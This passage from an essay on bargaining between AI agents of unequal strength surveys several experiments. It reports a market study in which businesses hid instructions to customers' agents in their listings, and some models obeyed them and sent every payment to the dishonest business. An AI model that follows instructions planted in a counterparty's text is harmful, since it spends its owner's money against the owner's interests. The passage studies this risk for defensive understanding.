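In Anthropic's experiment, everyone began with $100, but participants with the stronger model still bought for less and sold for more. Equal budgets would therefore not be enough to equalize bargaining power, and neither would equally capable agents if one side had far more money or much better alternatives. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions a proposal to certify agents' abilities so that they deal only with others of similar strength. This would protect weak agents from strong ones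 but could also cut them off from the best buyers and suppliers.

### What carries over from the small games

The arithmetic of offers carries over best. Whether the recipient is a learning program, a language model or a firm, an offer has to beat the recipient's other options, and a recipient that reveals how little it would accept tends to get less. The result that a lone payer keeps almost everything is less certain to carry over, because it depends on the payer seeing and using every advantage. The red players on Wyse and colleagues' boards did not do this.

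Findings about exploiting learners apply less directly to language models. LIO and M-FOS gained from partners that changed their policies after each episode. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it negotiates, so another agent can't train it into unpaid work in the same way. The other agent could still influence the model's memory of past deals, or what later models learn if developers train them on records of those deals.

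Unlike the agents in the small games, language models can also be misled by text from the other side. Some businesses in Bansal and colleagues' market claimed false awards or hid instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tricks. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and hidden instructions often led them to send every payment to the dishonest business. Such attacks cost almost nothing, so limits on budgets would not prevent them.

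The largest gap in the evidence on language models of unequal power concerns fines. None of these trading and contract experiments let one agent fine another at will, although one-sided fines did the most harm to the weaker prisoner. People often resist such pressure, as the junior workers did when they gave up money instead of meeting unfair demands. Agents acting for people might resist less. When Tewolde and colleagues examined models' stated reasons for their choices, a dislike of unequal outcomes almost never appeared. An agent told to earn as much as possible might therefore accept terms that its owner would have refused.
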